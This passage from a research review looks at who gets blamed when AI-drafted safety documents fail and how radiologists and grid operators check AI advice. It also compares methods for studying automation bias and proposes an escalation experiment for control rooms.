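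*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compared blame for an AI system with blame for its human user. In its first experiment, 50 participants judged both in the same case, and gave the AI 78 points for blame and the user 45. Nyilasy and colleagues instead asked whether a person gets more blame with an AI partner than with a human one. Both findings could be true of the same accident, even though they seem to conflict. For example, an operator might get 50 points after working with a colleague and 60 after working with an AI, while the AI gets 80. The AI's higher score wouldn't help the operator much, because an employer can't discipline software.

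In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI when someone followed selfish advice (37.8 points against 35.7). When someone defied the advice, the type of adviser made no difference. A two-point gap is too small to change many decisions, and participants' punishments didn't match their ratings of responsibility. Still, the gap is in the same direction as Nyilasy and colleagues' finding, so "the AI told me to" may be a slightly weaker excuse than "my colleague told me to".

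The survey results in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) are more reassuring for the person at the bottom of the chain. TRADESAFE, a company that sells workplace safety equipment, questioned 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades in September 2026. Respondents read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. They were told, at random, that a person had written it, that an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed the draft, or that an AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it.

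When the AI's unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed company leaders and 28% blamed the safety department, a total of 56%. Only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. The total for leaders and the safety department was 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when someone had reviewed the AI's draft. If the three groups were about equal in size, the gap between 56% and 49% could easily be chance, but the gap between 56% and 39% probably isn't.

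These answers are evidence against the moral crumple zone if the operator is the employee who handled the document. They are less reassuring for a safety engineer, who may well work in the safety department, because as many respondents blamed that department as blamed company leaders. The respondents were also workers judging an imaginary accident, and a manager or journalist might judge a real one differently.

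EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration faulted Purolea Cosmetics Lab in an April 2026 warning letter. The company had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records, and had not checked that they were accurate.

Company leaders may not know whether anyone is doing such checks. In the TRADESAFE survey, 74% of leaders reported that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Only 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who was accountable for errors in these documents. After an injury, a leader could sincerely blame a safety engineer for poorly reviewing a document the engineer had never seen.

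## How this judgement is studied

Leaders and safety professionals in the TRADESAFE survey disagreed about whether anyone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents. Another survey would not settle who was right, because a researcher would need to see the drafts, the review comments and preferably the reviewers at work. Studies of how engineers treat AI recommendations face the same difficulty, and every method has gaps.

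| Method | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Long observation at work | Ordinary habits, workarounds and conversations | Rare failures, and reasons people keep to themselves |
| Interviews about particular decisions | What someone noticed, expected and considered | Mistakes nobody noticed, and details people have forgotten |
| Recorded walkthroughs | The order in which people use a tool | How they use it on a busy shift |
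| Simulator experiments | Whether a change in the tool or procedure changes behaviour | Real consequences and months of experience |
| Override logs | What everyone clicked, over a long period | Why they clicked, and whether the advice was right |
| Accident and audit documents | Warnings and pressures that a company might not volunteer | How often the same conditions do no harm |

### Ten months among radiologists

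*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a good model for observing how people use AI advice at work. The researchers studied 40 radiologists at an American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they did more than 500 hours of fieldwork, took detailed notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks. They also read technical papers and regulatory filings about the AI tools.

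The researchers compared three departments where radiologists used AI. One used it to look for lung cancer on CT scans, another to look for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third to estimate the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. The radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI's result, so the researchers could often tell whether the advice had changed their minds.

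In each department, the AI disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases the researchers observed. The lung radiologists usually went back to the scan, changed the contrast and looked at earlier images. One of them examined three spots that only the AI had marked, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day, spent an average of less than three minutes on each, and tended to dismiss the AI's marks after a quick look. Lebovitz and colleagues report that radiologists in the breast and bone departments either ignored the AI or accepted its output without much reflection.

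The researchers started labelling their notes while still collecting them, and went back to gather more material on doubt and confusion about the AI because both came up so often. They used labels such as "pausing to consider AI results" and "quickly disregarding AI results", then mapped each kind of diagnosis step by step and compared the departments. Senior and junior radiologists used the tools similarly, and attitudes to AI were much the same everywhere, so neither seniority nor attitude could explain the difference between departments. The researchers attributed it to whether radiologists investigated surprising results, and they call these investigations "AI interrogation practices".

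A log of clicks would have missed this, because radiologists in all three departments routinely opened the AI's results.

The comparison is weaker at explaining why the lung radiologists investigated more. They had many cross-sections to look through, whereas a bone-age assessment relies on a single X-ray, and the breast radiologists were short of time. The study also couldn't establish who was right. In one case, a breast radiologist was worried about an area the AI hadn't marked. A colleague later looked at new images and judged it harmless, but only the patient's long-term health could confirm that.

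*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both base their judgements on the same shadow in an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Either error would be hard to measure by watching people work. However, an experiment's average result can conceal differences between groups as large as those between Urbanside's lung and breast departments.

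### What would change in a control room or design office

Lebovitz and colleagues recorded about two diagnoses an hour. If a grid operator consulted an AI tool twice in an eight-hour shift, observing 1,000 cases would take 4,000 hours. A researcher in a control room would therefore have to choose shifts when congestion was likely and study fewer cases in more detail.

The radiologists also trained students, so they often explained their reasoning aloud. An experienced operator may say nothing until they telephone someone. Observing an operator who is teaching a trainee would help, although people may give a trainee tidier reasons than the ones they acted on. If the operator calls someone, a second researcher may need to observe the other end of the call. Recording may not be possible, as Koster found at TenneT.

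A decision in a design office can take weeks, and much of the work happens in files. A researcher could follow one calculation from the AI's draft to the signature, collecting every version and review comment and attending the meetings, much as Röhl followed railway technicians from job to job. The versions would show what the engineer changed, but the researcher would have to ask what the engineer had checked and left unchanged.

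Few researchers can spend ten months in one place, and *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes a quicker combination of methods. Two researchers joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, which typically covered five to ten patients in about two hours. They then interviewed clinicians about the hardest cases of the day and, if there was time, asked them to work through two written cases. The written cases make clinicians easier to compare, because each team sees different patients. A researcher could do the same with grid operators at the end of a shift, while they still remember what they were thinking.

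### Reconstructing a past decision

Researchers can study older decisions with the critical decision method, a structured interview about a real and unusual event. Gary Klein and two colleagues developed it in 1988 in a project with fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. Researchers have since used it with structural and design engineers, among others.

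Klein's method grew out of the critical incident technique, an older kind of interview. Brown, Power and Gore (2024) explain in *Cognitive Task Analysis* that the older technique focuses on what a person did, while methods such as Klein's use the incident to find out how the person was thinking. The two kinds of interview still have much in common. In *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the American health agency AHRQ, the person first describes the incident from beginning to end. The interviewer then builds a timeline that includes thoughts as well as events such as alarms, picks the important moments and asks detailed questions about each.

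The TenneT operator discovered that a facility was producing 70 undeclared megawatts. An interviewer studying this case might pick the moments when the line reached 110%, when the alarms went off at 120%, and when the operator compared the declared and measured output. The interviewer could ask about the comparison what made the operator suspicious, what a normal case would have looked like, and what a less experienced colleague might have missed. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the answers in a table that lists what was difficult, which errors are common, and which cues and strategies helped. Trainers could use this table directly.

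Interviews rely on memory, which can be unreliable. Knowing how an event ended can make an early clue seem more obvious than it was. People also misjudge their own habits, as the Swedish air traffic controllers did. An interviewer can check the timeline against logs and telephone records, but can't use them to confirm what someone was thinking.

The method can also miss decisions that matter for studying automation bias. An operator who accepted a bad plan and never found out has no incident to describe, so it is better to choose some cases from the logs than to ask only for memorable ones.

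### Coding who perceives, decides and acts

The Joint Control Framework, which Viebahn and colleagues used to record operators working with GridOptions, gives researchers a common way to describe events moment by moment. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) set it out in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*. The analyst first lists the processes to be controlled and the people or machines that control them, then places each event on a timeline as a perception, a decision or an action, at one of six levels.

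| Level | Question | Example from a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | What kind of situation is this? | Congestion, or a voltage problem |
| Effects | What is the goal? | Avoiding overloads |
| Values | Which trade-offs matter? | Safety ahead of efficiency |
| Generic | What kind of plan could work? | A reusable plan for reconfiguring a substation |
| Implementation | How would it work here and now? | A switching sequence that respects voltage limits |
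| Physical | Which objects are involved? | The position of one breaker |

In Lundberg and Johansson's example of a landing, an air traffic controller sees an aircraft's position and call sign on the radar, a perception at the physical level. The controller recognises that the aircraft is ready to land, a decision at the level of frames. Next, the controller checks the wind, decides that it suits the landing and passes the information to the pilot. Finally, the controller scans the runway, decides it is clear and gives permission to land. All the information in this example is physical, so the controller has to work out the rest.

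Their other example is a design for managing drones over a city. The operator sees a map of congestion and sets a limit on it, and the software decides which drones may take off. The map shows what the operator needs to set the limit, but an operator who doubts the software has to look at individual drones. Researchers can use the timeline to find such shifts, where a person needs one kind of information and the screen shows another.

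Viebahn and colleagues count seven perceptions, seven decisions and six actions among the twenty steps in the GridOptions study. All six actions are in the software. The sequence stops before anyone calls a substation and has no step for rejecting every plan or asking a colleague. To study escalation, researchers would need a longer timeline that also covered the person who received the call.

The analyst also has to infer the decision when coding a recording, because it shows only a click and perhaps where someone looked. Lundberg and Johansson point out a similar problem for software meant to infer what an operator is doing, because different tasks can involve looking at the same things. They had not measured how much time their method takes compared with others, or tested it over a complete design project. The finished timeline doesn't show whether a decision was good, so someone has to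 judge that separately.

### Few experts, rare failures and restricted access

GridOptions had only eight users when it was evaluated. If all eight noticed an error that researchers had planted in a plan, the miss rate among similar operators could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Giving each operator more cases helps, but eight people judging twenty plans each provide less evidence about operators in general than 160 people judging one each.

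Students are easier to recruit than experienced operators. The 92 participants in Amazu and colleagues' formaldehyde simulator study had an average age of 25, whereas the six British railway technicians in Dadashi's study had worked in the industry for an average of 22 years. Students can show that a display is confusing, but they are less suited to showing whether an experienced operator would distrust the advice, because they lack the experience that would make it look odd.

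Access to real operators usually depends on their employer, which may also own the tool. Two of the five people who wrote the GridOptions evaluation worked for TenneT. The team could study every user in the actual control room, and disclosed that it had not tested a poor recommendation. But an employer may prefer to show a tool at its best. Outside researchers can ask for a written agreement that lets them choose the cases and publish unfavourable results.

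Operators may also check more carefully when someone is watching. A long stay probably reduces this effect, since it is hard to keep up extra care for ten months. Researchers could test for the effect by comparing logs from shifts with and without an observer. If operators opened twice as many detailed tables when a researcher was present, the observations would not reflect ordinary shifts well.

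Even a patient observer may never see a serious failure. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who watches 1,000 has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. In *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024) considered the situations they wanted to study too rare to observe, so they reconstructed them in workshops with people who control aircraft, ships and trains. Two or three experts from each field had ten minutes to write down what they would do in a realistic scenario. They then arranged their notes on a simplified Joint Control Framework timeline.

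In all three scenarios, the sign of trouble was visible for some time before the operator noticed it. The train controller overlooked a stop signal until the driver telephoned. But the workshops could not capture exact timing, and describing a missed signal is much calmer than discovering one. An override would also mean something different in each field, because the ship traffic officers could only advise captains, and separate safety systems dealt with hazards on the railway.

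Confidentiality makes these studies harder to check. Lundberg and colleagues could not publish the train video behind one scenario because it was sensitive. A company could at least let an independent researcher review the original material.

Regulators and official inquiries can often see material that a company would not show a visitor, which is how the Norwegian auditors learned about cancelled safety measures and alarm exemptions. But accident inquiries begin with a bad outcome and choose their witnesses, as the Challenger commission did. The same warning may have come up many times without an accident, so researchers should also look for similar decisions that ended well.

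### People who change as they use a tool

An operator may behave quite differently after a year with an AI tool than in the first week. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring a global effect and an immediate effect, as well as habituation and skilling. The percentages in the invented example below are the share of correct decisions in week ten.

| Effect | Comparison in week ten | Difference |
|---|---|---|
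| Global | AI from the start (74%) against never any AI (70%) | +4 points |
| Immediate | AI for the first time (80%) against never any AI (70%) | +10 points |
| Habituation | AI from the start (74%) against AI for the first time (80%) | −6 points |
| Skilling | AI just taken away (67%) against never any AI (70%) | −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a small benefit, but not that the tool had lost more than half of its initial value. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out why, because people might have started to accept every recommendation or become annoyed and inattentive. If the tool did harm at first and helped later, the company should probably give people more practice before they use it for real decisions.

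Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. People are randomly assigned to groups that always have the AI, never have it, start using it at different times, or lose it at different times. A trial with five time periods needs ten groups, so TenneT's eight operators would be too few even with one person in each.

Many trials instead show the AI's advice for some decisions and hide it for others, at random. This suits small teams better, but habits carry over from one decision to the next. Suppose long use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with a tool that is right 90% of the time, in decisions with two possible answers. If the trial shows the advice only half of the time, people form only half of the habit. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, the trial would then underestimate the tool's long-run effect on accuracy by eight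 points. (Accuracy rises in this case because the tool is usually right, but people also accept more of its mistakes.)

The stepped trial avoids this bias, but its estimates are less precise. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed about 175 people to have the smaller overall error when the automation bias was strong. It needed nearly 3,700 when the automation bias was weak, which is more operators than any control room has.

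Two of its assumptions are also hard to meet in a control room. The first is that people are unaffected by each other's experience with the tool, but operators who share a room will talk about it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites in such cases. The second is that the tool stays the same throughout the study. That was easier to ensure at Urbanside, because American rules prevented approved systems from learning while in use and suppliers needed further approval for updates.

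One part of the proposal would be useful even for a team of eight. While the advice is hidden, the software can still record what it would have recommended. The company can then see how often operators reach the same answer by themselves, which an ordinary override log doesn't show.

### A possible study of escalation

Research on escalating AI recommendations is so scarce that even a modest study would help. A grid company could give some operators a button that sends a doubtful plan to an on-call forecaster, together with the age of the forecast and the deadline, while other operators keep the usual telephone list. The hypothesis is that operators with the button will carry out fewer wrong plans without missing more deadlines for right ones.

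The researchers would start with ten eight-hour shifts at each of three grid companies, 240 hours in all. They would draw most shifts at random from days when forecasts predicted congestion, and include some nights and quiet days. For every doubt, they would note whom the operator called, what information the operator passed on and when the answer came. These notes would also show how the telephone list works in practice, so that the experiment doesn't compare the button with an unrealistically bad alternative.

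They would then use the critical decision method for eight past cases at each company. They would pick the cases from the logs: two plans that operators accepted, two that operators overrode, two that operators escalated and two occasions when nobody opened the tool.

Twenty-four operators would each spend two half-days in a simulator, one with the button and one with the telephone list. Half of them, chosen at random, would start with the button. Each session would have ten cases, eight with a sound plan and two with a wrong one. Across the two sessions, the four errors could be an outdated forecast, a voltage problem, a switch that nobody can operate remotely and a maintenance crew still at work in the substation. The simulator would have to contain a clue to each error, such as solar output well below the forecast, because otherwise operators could catch it only by luck. Engineers from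 a fourth company would check all the plans beforehand. The same forecaster would answer in both sessions and take equally long to investigate.

Wrong plans would make up 20% of the cases, probably far more than in real work. If only 1% were wrong, each operator would need 200 cases to see two wrong plans. The higher share may make operators suspicious, so the researchers could compare the two sessions but should not treat the error rates as estimates for a live control room.

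Two people would separately code the recordings with the Joint Control Framework. The coding would help distinguish operators who never looked at the solar output from those who looked at it, had doubts and still didn't ask. The first group may need a better display, while the second may need more time or authority. Short interviews after each session would check the coders' guesses.

The researchers would plant errors only in the simulator. Operators would agree beforehand that some advice might be wrong, and would learn which plans were wrong after both sessions. Their employers would see only combined results, because a manager could easily identify one of eight operators from a job title and a shift. During the live observations, a researcher who noticed an immediate danger would speak up, even if that spoiled the data. The companies could remove security details from the published results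 but could not block the findings.

Each arrangement would produce 48 decisions about wrong plans, enough to estimate the difference to within about 20 percentage points. Suppose the researchers predict in advance that the button will reduce the share of wrong plans carried out from 60% to 35%. A difference close to zero would count against the hypothesis, as would a clear rise in the number of right plans that missed their deadlines. A fall of ten points would be inconclusive. More calls to the forecaster would not be enough to support the hypothesis, because operators might only be escalating plans they would otherwise have rejected themselves.
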